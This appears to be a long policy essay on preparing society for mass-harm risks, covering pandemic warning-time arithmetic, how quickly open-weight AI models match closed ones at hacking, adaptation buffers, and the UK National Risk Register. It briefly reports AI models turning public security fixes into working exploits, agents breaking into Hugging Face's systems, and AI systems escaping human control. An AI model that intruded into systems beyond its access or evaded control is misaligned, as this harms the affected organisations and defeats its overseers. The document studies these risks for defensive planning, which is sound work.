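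A trial on Australia, using public data, found several possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better security practices in government. It couldn't show whether Australia was resilient enough, because Gandhi and colleagues had no agreed standard to compare it with and many of their sources only ranked countries against one another. They also couldn't find a cybersecurity index with enough published detail. Indicators like these can help a government find neglected defenses, but they don't provide values for c, g and e, so the government can't use them to work out which halving is cheapest.

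In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. A company adds to society's vulnerability when its agents become part of critical infrastructure. It can add to coping capacity by giving customers tools that detect failures quickly, and to adaptive capacity by limiting what agents may do in critical fields. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are evidence of what the company offers but not of how well its offerings work in a real failure.

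Some researchers favor decentralized defenses partly because people close to a failure often have the best information and can react quickly. But they also acknowledge a serious objection to the word "resilience", which is that companies can use it to argue against regulation and make everyone else responsible for adjusting to their products. A company that sells both a risky agent and the tool for monitoring it could score well on coping capacity while increasing the overall danger. An assessment should therefore weigh what the company adds to vulnerability against what it contributes to defense.

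Current programs vary greatly in size. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, totaling up to £4 million, to projects that protect societal systems. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for work such as public education and marking AI-generated media. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a range of causes, including technical work on resilience to AI. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is funding tools that translate old computer code into a language that rules out a common class of software flaws. This could remove some flaws permanently, while public education has to be updated as new kinds of fakes appear.

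Preparation faces obstacles besides money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends preparing for incidents, particularly where prevention is difficult, but warns that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. Resilient systems improve through repeated testing, but there are few opportunities to test them.

### Many defenders or one decision-maker

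Isolated refuges are a form of resilience that a community, a company or a government can each build without asking the others. Humanity survives if a single refuge succeeds, which is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. If ten refuges each have an independent 20% chance of surviving and rebuilding, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But a virus with a long incubation period could infect all of them before anyone noticed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite an argument that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

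When a warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles, preventing a nuclear war depends on the one leader who controls the country's weapons deciding not to launch. Households can store food in case of a nuclear winter, but they can't stop the launch. Giving more people the power to launch would increase the danger, since any one of them could act on the false alarm.

But prevention doesn't always need a central authority, and people can't always arrange resilience for themselves. Each company can prevent some AI accidents by limiting how fast its agents act and what they can reach, whereas stopping terrorists with an engineered virus may require the preventive policing that Bostrom describes. The scaling label is often a better guide to who must act, because leverage gives a few people both the power to cause harm and the best chance of stopping it.

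AI accidents can require both kinds of defense. Jackson advises individuals who let an AI agent manage their money to keep a separate account that it can't touch, and infrastructure operators to keep manual controls working. He also expects companies to face a weakest-link problem with careless business partners. The operator of a data center that runs AI systems for many customers is in the best position to stop a system that is causing damage elsewhere. But picking out one customer's system is hard, and without better tools the operator may have to shut down the whole center or disconnect it from the network.

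## Warning time and speed of harm

Warning time is the interval between the first usable sign of a threat and the point at which mass harm becomes unavoidable. In that interval, people can isolate the sick, shut down infected computers or hand out masks. A data center operator can disconnect a harmful AI system in time only if somebody notices the damage early.

Another interval starts long before any incident, when a developer builds the first AI model with a dangerous capability, and ends when models with that capability are generally available. In the meantime, people can fix software flaws, stockpile masks and agree on who will do what in an emergency. A country could have half a year to prepare for a new kind of attack but only a few hours to react when one comes.

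### Growth during a delay

Suppose one person catches a new virus and the number of cases then doubles at a steady rate. After one doubling there are 2 cases, after two there are 4, and after n there are 2^n. The number of doublings is the total delay divided by the doubling time, so by the time countermeasures take effect, one case has become

2^((detection time + response time) / doubling time)

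Detection time runs from the first infection until somebody notices the outbreak, and response time runs from then until countermeasures work. If each lasts 30 days and cases double every three days, cases will double 20 times over the two periods, growing about a millionfold.

| Detection time | Response time | Doubling time | Doublings | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3 days | 20 | 1,048,576 |
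| 12 days | 30 days | 3 days | 14 | 16,384 |
| 30 days | 12 days | 3 days | 14 | 16,384 |
| 12 days | 12 days | 3 days | 8 | 256 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 6 days | 10 | 1,024 |

Cutting detection from 30 days to 12 avoids six doublings, which makes the outbreak 64 times smaller. Shortening the response by 18 days has the same effect, so a planner can save days wherever it is cheapest. Slowing the spread helps even more in this example. Masks and school closures that doubled the doubling time would make the outbreak a thousand times smaller without stopping it.

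The same arithmetic applies to a deliberate attack. Infecting eight people at the start instead of one puts the outbreak three doublings ahead, which gives defenders nine fewer days to respond. Infecting a thousand gives them 30 fewer days.

The formula works only in the early stages. Under it, the virus would infect all 8 billion people in 99 days, but growth slows as fewer people are left to infect and as frightened people stay at home. Many harms don't grow by doubling. If phone scammers call the same number of people every day, cutting the total delay from 60 days to 42 reduces the losses by 30%, compared with more than 98% for the outbreak. Early detection is therefore most valuable against cascading risks.

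### Wildfire pandemics

COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021, but developing them and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. The US government aims to make vaccines widely available to residents within 130 days of sequencing the next pandemic virus. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) points out that even this could be too slow. The Omicron variant infected a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced.

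Omicron was mild enough that many people lived fairly normally while it spread, and a deadlier virus would probably spread more slowly through a frightened population. But the 130 days are only a target, so relying on vaccines alone would be reckless.

Gopal and colleagues worry most about two kinds of pandemic. The first, a "wildfire" pandemic, is fast and obvious. They define it as one whose virus kills more than 20% of the people who fall ill and, when nobody is immune, passes from each infected person to more than 5.5 others on average. They find only one natural virus, smallpox, that might have met this definition in four thousand years of crowded cities and busy trade routes. They think such a virus is more likely to come from deliberate release than from nature.

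Most people could shelter at home from such a virus, but the workers who supply food, water, power and policing could not. If too many of them died or refused to work, households would run out of supplies, and people who went looking for food would spread the virus further. Fear alone might cause this, because workers who hear about colleagues infecting their families may stay away from work even when cases are falling.

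These workers therefore need protection that works and that they believe will work. N95 masks block 79 to 90% of coronavirus particles when people wear them correctly, and less when they fit loosely. Gopal and colleagues propose supplying respirators instead, which would blow sterile air around the wearer's face and remove more than 99.97% of infectious particles. Existing models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable, so a comfortable one at about $200 is still a design goal. It is also uncertain whether workers would trust it with their lives.

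Stockpiled respirators can be delivered faster than a vaccine can be developed, which shortens the response. Workers who keep essential services running from day to day would get them first. People who repair equipment and make spare parts would need them within weeks or months, before machines start to fail.

### Stealth pandemics

A threat can move slowly and still give no warning. Gopal and colleagues describe a "stealth" pandemic in which a virus causes mild symptoms or none while it infects most of humanity, then disables or kills people years later. HIV has a long delay like this but spreads slowly. No known virus combines HIV's delay and lethality with the fast spread of COVID-19, which made people ill within days, though a skilled attacker might try to build one because it would be hard to notice.

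Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections with such a virus double every ten days and that the first victims fall seriously ill after three years. If growth stayed steady, half of humanity would be infected after about 320 days. Doctors who waited for sick patients would get their first sign roughly two years after that, so there would be no warning time, even though the harm is slower than in a wildfire pandemic.

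Laboratories could detect a virus that spreads without noticeable symptoms by regularly sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft and looking for any fragment that was becoming steadily more common. They would not need to know in advance what the fragment was. In the example, a system that detected the virus once one person in 10,000 was infected would raise the alarm after about 196 days, leaving about four months before half the world had caught it.

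An early laboratory alarm is useful only if people believe it, and officials would have to act on it before patients began to fill the hospitals. Gopal and colleagues propose recruiting respected scientists and doctors beforehand, who could judge the threat within days and persuade the public. Gopal and colleagues think the genome would very likely show obvious signs of malicious engineering, which would make this easier.

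### Delay, detect and defend

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) offers a plan that covers both intervals. "Delay" means postponing when attackers gain the means to cause a pandemic. Esvelt proposes a treaty against research that identifies pandemic-capable viruses, liability for catastrophic outcomes, and universal DNA-synthesis screening, which he expects to reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. "Detect" means sequencing of the kind described above. "Defend" includes respirators, local production of essential goods, and ceiling lights that kill germs with short-wavelength ultraviolet light. He says the lights can remove over 90% of germs from air and surfaces in seconds and appear harmless to people.

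In the past, biological techniques spread slowly enough to provide some delay without any special effort. Esvelt estimates that a typical advance in a leading laboratory takes one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach high school students. But his count of capable people implies that publishing the genome of a virus that could cause a pandemic would remove much of this delay at once.

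He wants to restrict dangerous information and materials only until the world has reliable ways to contain a pandemic. The length of the restrictions would depend on how quickly people built those defenses.

### How long do AI capabilities stay scarce?

The most capable AI models are usually closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer, who can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. Anyone can download, modify and privately run an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a common estimate of how long developers can control access to a new capability.

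Epoch AI, a research organization, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 narrow tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

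Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later scored the company's next model, GLM-5.3, on a hacking index.

| Source | What the tests cover | Models or period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Spring and early summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
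| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend, partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. However, some private testers may have run open-weight models through services that made the models perform worse.

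An average lag can also be wrong for a particular capability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking skills, in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that similarly capable models "have now arrived", less than six months later. But Barry's lag, if counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, puts the model level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the two assessments also measure different things, and a model that trails on a broad index can still build a complete attack.

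### Falling training costs

Without open-weight releases, new capabilities would spread more slowly, as training became cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image-recognition model that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. They attribute falling costs to better chips, which doubled the computing available per dollar about every two years, and to better algorithms, which halved the computing needed for this task about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost every 6.5 months or so:

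1 / (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5 months

Someone with a smaller budget then has to wait about

6.5 × log₂(original cost / budget) months

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At this rate, a group with $1 million would need to wait about 43 months to match it. The rate comes from image recognition and may not hold for language models, although the cost of matching GPT-3 fell similarly. An open-weight release removes the wait because someone else has already paid for the training. Even home users don't wait long, since models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best earlier models within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

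Cheaper training gives more people a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets the developers with the most money train still better models, which is the performance effect. These developers usually stay ahead and can use their lead for defense. The lead shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling that everyone can reach. It may also be of little use in biology, since a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

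### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first AI models with a dangerous capability and widely available models that have it. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal to track advanced chips, guard models against theft and build in safeguards, in order to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts that terrorists could misuse AI to cause mass deaths and that society isn't ready, but she thinks permanent restriction would fail.

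Like Bernardi and colleagues, she argues that any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox, keeps getting cheaper to reach and so harder to restrict. She compares this to a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

She would use the buffer to prepare society. Governments could stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies improve their computer security. Software companies could build the newest models into defensive products before attackers get anything comparable. She offers these only as illustrations, as she is not an expert in either field.

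Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest models closed for some months or years, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. Toner thinks the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but this doesn't refute her view, because a useful forecast should come before the capability.

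Toner acknowledges that this might not work, because several threats could arrive together or defenses could take too long to build. There might be no buffer if somebody found a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Her argument also excludes AI systems that escape human control, since society has little experience of adapting to those.

### Can defenders finish in time?

Four to seven months is much longer than a single software fix usually takes to reach users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 19 days between a Firefox security fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users. Microsoft's automatic service for organizations takes about seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of a fleet's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Other organizations often need many weeks or months.

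Defenders made some use of the buffer in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws the model had found. The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, so it doesn't show how many the partners repaired before similar models spread.

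Each fix also starts another race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, which they can find by comparing the old and new versions of the program. That comparison used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built its first working attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine in under an hour, and eight in about 12 hours. It also built eight attacks that took full control of a Windows machine, for about $2,000 each.

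These were only partial break-ins, because the Firefox tests left out the rest of the browser and the Windows attacks needed an ordinary user's access to begin with. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more complete attack built by GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. For about $1,000 in computing, the model turned published fixes that users had not yet received into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer when a web page loaded. The attack worked against six Firefox releases.

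A buffer of several months may be long enough to clear out old flaws, but not to protect anyone who is slow to install later fixes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. That is shorter than Firefox's median delay for one fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates, but hospitals and factories will find it harder to do the same.

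Making a model generally available also helps defenders that no company chose as partners. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The same article quotes a critic who thinks this benefit is overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't.

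Physical protection takes longer to provide than software fixes. If a country had 20 million essential workers and could make a million respirators a month (both invented figures), it would need 20 months to equip them all, about three to five times the lag that AISI measured. AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other capabilities, so the buffer for biology could be longer or shorter.

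### When is a threat prevent-only?

Let H be the time from the start of an incident until a stated level of harm becomes irreversible. A threat is prevent-only if

detection time + response time > H

Warning time is H minus detection time, so this is the same as asking whether the response takes longer than the warning time. If it does, a response that begins after the first sign comes too late.

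The table applies this test to the two kinds of pandemic. It assumes that the fast virus doubles every three days and that essential services fail once 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, have caught it. Reaching that number takes 79 days from one case, or 49 days from a thousand. The hidden virus is the one in the earlier example, and its harm becomes irreversible when half of humanity has caught it. The response times are also assumptions, except for the vaccine's, which is the American target, counted from detection.

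| Threat and response | Detection (days) | Response (days) | H (days) | Prevent-only? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast virus, new vaccine | 30 | 130 | 79 | Yes |
| Fast virus, stockpiled respirators | 30 | 14 | 79 | No |
| Fast virus with 1,000 first cases, stockpiled respirators | 30 | 14 | 49 | No, by 5 days |
| Hidden virus, doctors wait for symptoms | 1,095 | Any | 319 | Yes |
| Hidden virus, sewage sequencing | 196 | 100 | 319 | No, by 23 days |

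The same virus can be prevent-only in a country that relies on vaccines and manageable in one that has stockpiled respirators, so the label depends on the available defenses as well as the threat. Assessors also have to agree on the level of harm, because a threat could be prevent-only for a hundred deaths but not for a hundred million. For a large risk such as an asteroid strike, or a leverage risk such as a nuclear launch, H may be so short that almost any response after the start is too late.

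The criterion of detection and response has a serious gap, because some protection works without any warning. Germ-killing lights and building air filters work whether or not anyone has noticed an outbreak. Rewriting software in a language that rules out a whole class of flaws protects it even if nobody detects the attacker. A society with such protection can suffer little harm even from a threat it can't detect and respond to in time.

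Installed protection can give people time to respond to an outbreak even if it doesn't stop all transmission. Suppose each case infects three others and cases double every three days. If 60% of infections happen in rooms with germ-killing lights, and the lights prevent 90% of those, infections fall by 54% and each case infects 1.38 others. The outbreak still grows, but if the time between one infection and the next stays the same, one case becomes about 58 after 60 days instead of about a million.

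"Prevent-only" means that people must act before the incident. They may be able to do so by protecting the targets, so the name is misleading if it suggests that the only option is to keep the technology away from attackers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would count a working air filter as response, since it limits an outbreak that has already started, but somebody has to buy it beforehand.

If people can install enough protection before a dangerous capability is widely available, they may not need to restrict the capability further. If installation takes 20 months and the capability would be widely available in six, a restriction would have to delay it by another 14 months. Toner's argument leaves room for such a delay. But if nobody knows how to build adequate protection, the restriction has no end date and becomes more intrusive as the technology gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues still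 want governments to prepare ways of limiting the spread of capabilities that heavily favor attackers, and they think biotechnology may be one of the fields where this is necessary.

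## National risk registers

Protection that has to be in place before an incident costs money even if the incident never happens, so governments need a way to decide which emergencies to prepare for. Many keep a national risk register, a list of possible emergencies scored by likelihood and potential harm. The UK government published its latest, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July as the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a shorter government document that explains the method.

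### How a pandemic gets its score

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Owners follow a common rule because officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

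In the pandemic scenario, a new respiratory disease makes half the population ill. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, assumes that 4% of those people need hospital treatment and 2.5% die. For a population of about 67 million, that means 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario leaves out government measures and changes in behavior that might slow the disease. It therefore shows how large the problem could be, but not how much a stockpile of respirators would reduce it.

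The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years. For a pandemic, the estimate is 5 to 25%. If the chance is the same every year, that is 1 to 5.6% a year, or one such pandemic every 18 to 100 years on average.

Assessors then score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven scales: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behavior and international relations. They combine these into one overall score, which, according to the guide, is driven by the most severe consequences. A pandemic gets a 5, or "catastrophic".

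Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the result for missing information and inconsistent scores. Each score also gets a confidence rating. Finally, the risk goes onto a matrix with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

Britain's 2026 register places a pandemic and the loss of drinking water in the same cell of its risk matrix. A year earlier, the loss of drinking water was in the lowest of the five impact bands. The government moved it to the highest after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services than it had expected. Nothing suggests that the water system itself deteriorated that much in a year, so a score can depend heavily on how far the assessors trace the consequences.

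### Attacks and accidents

Assessors estimate the likelihood of floods, accidents and natural pandemics from data, models and expert judgment. For terrorism and cyberattacks, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, then combine the three into a single percentage. They assess these malicious risks over two years instead of five because the threats change faster.

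The register puts both kinds of risk on the same grid to allow "like-for-like comparison", but it assesses their likelihood over different periods, which makes the comparison uneven. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has a 9.6% chance of happening within five years and a 4% chance within two. A natural disaster that frequent, assessed over five years, would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood, while an equally frequent attack, assessed over two, would score 3.

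Intent, capability and vulnerability roughly match quantities discussed above: how many people want to cause mass harm, how many are able to, and how well the targets can defend themselves. So someone in government makes at least a rough judgment of how easy an attack is. But the register gives only the final percentage, which can be the same for very different situations. An attack with a 60% chance of being attempted in two years and a 5% chance of working comes to 3%, as does one with a 5% chance of being attempted and a 60% chance of working. If the first attack would be carried out by unskilled people and the second by experts, an AI tool that doubled the success rate of unskilled attackers would raise the first to 6%, in the next band up, but might not change the second.

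To preserve secrecy, the register also sorts some of its most sensitive risks into groups and plots only the average score for each group. An attack in the top impact band and one in the bottom band could then appear together as a moderate risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition gives identical scores to new entries for cyberattacks on data centers, water companies and police systems. The scores could match because they were averaged or because the three risks are equally serious. Each is rated "moderate", while the entry for water failure is rated "catastrophic". This difference does not show that accidents threaten the water supply more than hackers do, because the two scores describe different scenarios and the cyberattack score may be an average.

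### A thousand deaths or a million

The 2025 edition gives examples of what each impact score means.

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

These bands probably still apply, since the figures that Infosecurity Magazine reports for a moderate risk in 2026 match the third row.

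The top band has no upper limit, so an explosion that killed 1,001 people and a pandemic that killed a million would both score 5 for deaths. The upper limit of each lower band is about five times that of the band before it. If the scale continued this way, the 840,000 deaths in the pandemic scenario would score 9. The death of 15% of the British population, Bostrom's threshold applied to one country, would score 10.

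"Catastrophic" therefore means much less harm here than in research on AI. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, a thousand times the British figure. The survey's economic threshold, $100 billion, is closer to the British one.

A low ceiling on the impact scale is reasonable for emergency planning, because any event that kills thousands of people in Britain calls for a national response. The text of the pandemic entry also gives the expected death toll. But a minister who looks only at the grid can't see that one catastrophic risk is hundreds of times larger than another.

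The scores also focus on harm within the UK. The register gives a 4 to a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies, one band below the loss of drinking water. That may be a fair estimate of the effect on Britain, but it would be far too low as a measure of harm to humanity.

### What a matrix gets wrong

The American risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. The British bands allow both errors. Expected deaths within a single cell can range from about 50 (a 5% chance of 1,001) to 210,000 (a 25% chance of 840,000). A 6% chance of 1,001 deaths and a 24% chance of 1,000 get the same likelihood score, but the first gets a higher impact score even though it means 60 expected deaths and the second means 240.

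Cox also found that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when more frequent risks tend to be less severe. Disasters commonly follow this pattern, which is the reason for having a separate category of catastrophic risk.

The register contains a partial defense, although it doesn't address Cox directly. It uses uneven bands to fit very large and very small risks on one page, and on each risk's own page, lines around the dot show the uncertainty. The register is meant to cover a representative range of emergencies rather than everything that could go wrong, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. The exact ranking hardly matters to someone checking whether hospitals have enough generators, but it matters a great deal to someone dividing a budget between generators and vaccines.

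Scoring a reasonable worst case can understate a risk, because assessors first discard the most extreme versions. Suppose, with invented odds, that the standard pandemic has a 15% chance of happening in five years, and an engineered one that kills half of Britain has a 0.5% chance. The standard pandemic would account for 126,000 expected deaths and the engineered one for about 168,000, so leaving out the engineered one as too unlikely would hide more than half of the expected deaths.

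The government has changed this part of the method since COVID-19. Until 2023, its pandemic scenario assumed a disease like influenza. The 2025 edition adds variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and says that plans now cover five routes of transmission. These variations help planners avoid preparing only for the kind of disease that caused the last pandemic. But they mainly change the pathogen and how it spreads, and they don't raise the death toll to anything near the scale that worries Bostrom.

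Scoring risks one at a time can also miss emergencies that coincide, such as a cyberattack during a heatwave. In *National Security* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that officials are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks whenever they update the assessment. The 2026 edition includes eight linked scenarios, which is some evidence that they do.

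A House of Lords committee on extreme risks complained in 2021 that the whole process was needlessly secretive. In the *Foreword* to the 2023 register, the UK government said that "we need to be more open than ever" about risks, but the grouped scores show that this openness still has limits.

### Where AI appears

AI has no score of its own in the register. The government separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm gradually over years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

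The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, separately assesses 26 chronic risks. It doesn't score their likelihood or impact, on the grounds that scoring is less effective for long-running problems that affect whole systems. Instead, it describes the evidence, possible futures and examples of responses for each risk, and maps how the risks affect one another. It links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (because AI might help design a bioweapon), cyberattacks, fraud, organized crime and disinformation. It also warns that open-source models in particular could empower less sophisticated attackers, so it considers ease of misuse, but only qualitatively.

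The analysis therefore treats AI as a separate risk but gives no scores, while the register scores risks and treats AI as something that amplifies them. The two are connected because risk owners must show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI make acute ones worse. For example, the guide says that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them faster and easier to launch. This should raise their likelihood scores, but readers can't see by how much. The scoring bands are also so wide that the likelihood of a cyberattack could rise from 6% to 24% without changing its score.

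Voice scams and the release of a virus appear in different documents. Fraud counts as a chronic risk and gets no score, however much money victims lose in total, while a pandemic gets one of the highest scores on the grid. This is defensible, since separate scam calls don't require the emergency services, but it means the register can't compare the two.

AI systems that escape human control fit neither document well. Jarvis was asked whether the next register would include them. In his written answer from February, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he didn't promise that it would, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers such scenarios. The guide to the July edition describes new entries on digital outages, data centers, water, gas supply, criminal justice and interference in democracy, but none on loss of control.

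The register has to treat a risk as either malicious or not, which makes some AI risks hard to assess. An AI system pursuing a harmful goal has no human attacker whose intent an assessor could judge, and there is little accident data to use instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), an American report that sorts AI risks by threat, vulnerability and consequence, addresses this by adding control to capability and intent when it considers AI as a source of threat. Assessors could then consider control as well, but they would still lack the data to judge it.

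### Other official assessments

Public bodies in the same country can give different estimates of pandemic risk. UKHSA, the agency responsible for protecting England's public health, covers health emergencies over the same five years as the register in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). The assessment puts the chance of a pandemic caused by influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, while the register puts it at 5 to 25%. The agency may have had a milder pandemic in mind, in which case both could be right, but the headline figures alone don't show this.

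In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for a broader assessment of threats that could set back or end human civilization, with estimates for the next 30 years. The research organization RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024. It covered six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. Unlike the British register, it treated AI both as a hazard in itself and as something that could worsen the others.

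| Assessment | What it covers | Period | Treatment of extremes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK register | Acute risks to the UK | 2 years for attacks, 5 for the rest | Leaves out highly unlikely versions; one band for everything above 1,000 deaths |
| UKHSA | Health emergencies | 5 years | Worst plausible outcomes |
| UK chronic risks analysis | 26 long-term problems, including AI | No fixed period | Describes possible futures without scoring them |
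| RAND | Six global hazards, including AI | 30 years | Civilizational collapse and extinction are the subject |

The longer period changes which risks seem worth attention. A hazard with a 0.2% chance over five years is at the edge of the lowest British likelihood band. At the same rate, its chance over 30 years is 1.2%, which few people would ignore if the result were the end of civilization. The 2025 register's published list of risks includes neither an asteroid strike nor an AI system out of control, both of which fall within RAND's remit.

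Thirty years is a long time in AI, however, so any estimate for the 2050s is largely guesswork. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, gives policymakers several possible futures to plan for instead of probabilities. This suits a technology with such uncertain effects, but it doesn't help them decide whether to spend more on AI risks than on floods.

### Who has to act?

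A register names an owner for every risk, but this only partly establishes who must act, because it mostly identifies who will assess the risk and lead the response. Since the COVID-19 inquiry's first report, the UK government has revised how it oversees each catastrophic risk and set up a committee of ministers to supervise long-term resilience. Local forums of emergency services and councils plan the response in their own areas.

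The owner of a risk depends on the kind of emergency. The register's bird flu scenario assumes a strain that rarely infects people, so the response mainly requires vets, slaughter teams and laboratories. If the strain spread easily between people, the health department would take over the public health response. A dangerous human virus could appear under three headings. A natural pandemic has the top impact score. An accidental release from a laboratory scored only 2 for impact in the 2025 edition, presumably because that scenario stops short of a pandemic. A deliberate release would count as a biological attack. All three might require the same masks and vaccines, but different people are responsible for preventing them.

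The register covers response in much more detail than prevention. Under "pandemic" it lists disease surveillance, contact tracing, protective equipment and the ability to develop vaccines quickly. The guide adds some distributed measures, such as asking businesses to plan for long staff absences and charities to help with vaccination. Neither document explains whether such measures would be enough if nobody restricted the means of making a virus. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing AI risks. But in the British system, only departments and other government organizations are risk owners, so a company that could prevent a harm by withholding a model isn't listed as one.

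A planner choosing between distributed hardening and central control would need to know how easy the attack is, how many people could carry it out, and how much warning there would be. The register has no scale for any of these. Governments have good reason to keep the first two classified, since a public ranking of the easiest ways to kill a thousand people would help attackers. Warning time is often less sensitive. A hospital that knew it would have two weeks to respond to a wildfire pandemic could conclude that it needs to buy respirators now.

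## Harm thresholds in AI laws and company safety frameworks

Three American states have given legal duties to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, whereas only public bodies can be responsible for a risk in Britain's register. Each state's law defines the harms that legislators were worried about, and so contains a small typology of mass harm. The European Union has its own typology, as do the companies' safety frameworks, which set out how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protection.

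### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The three state laws use the same figures. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

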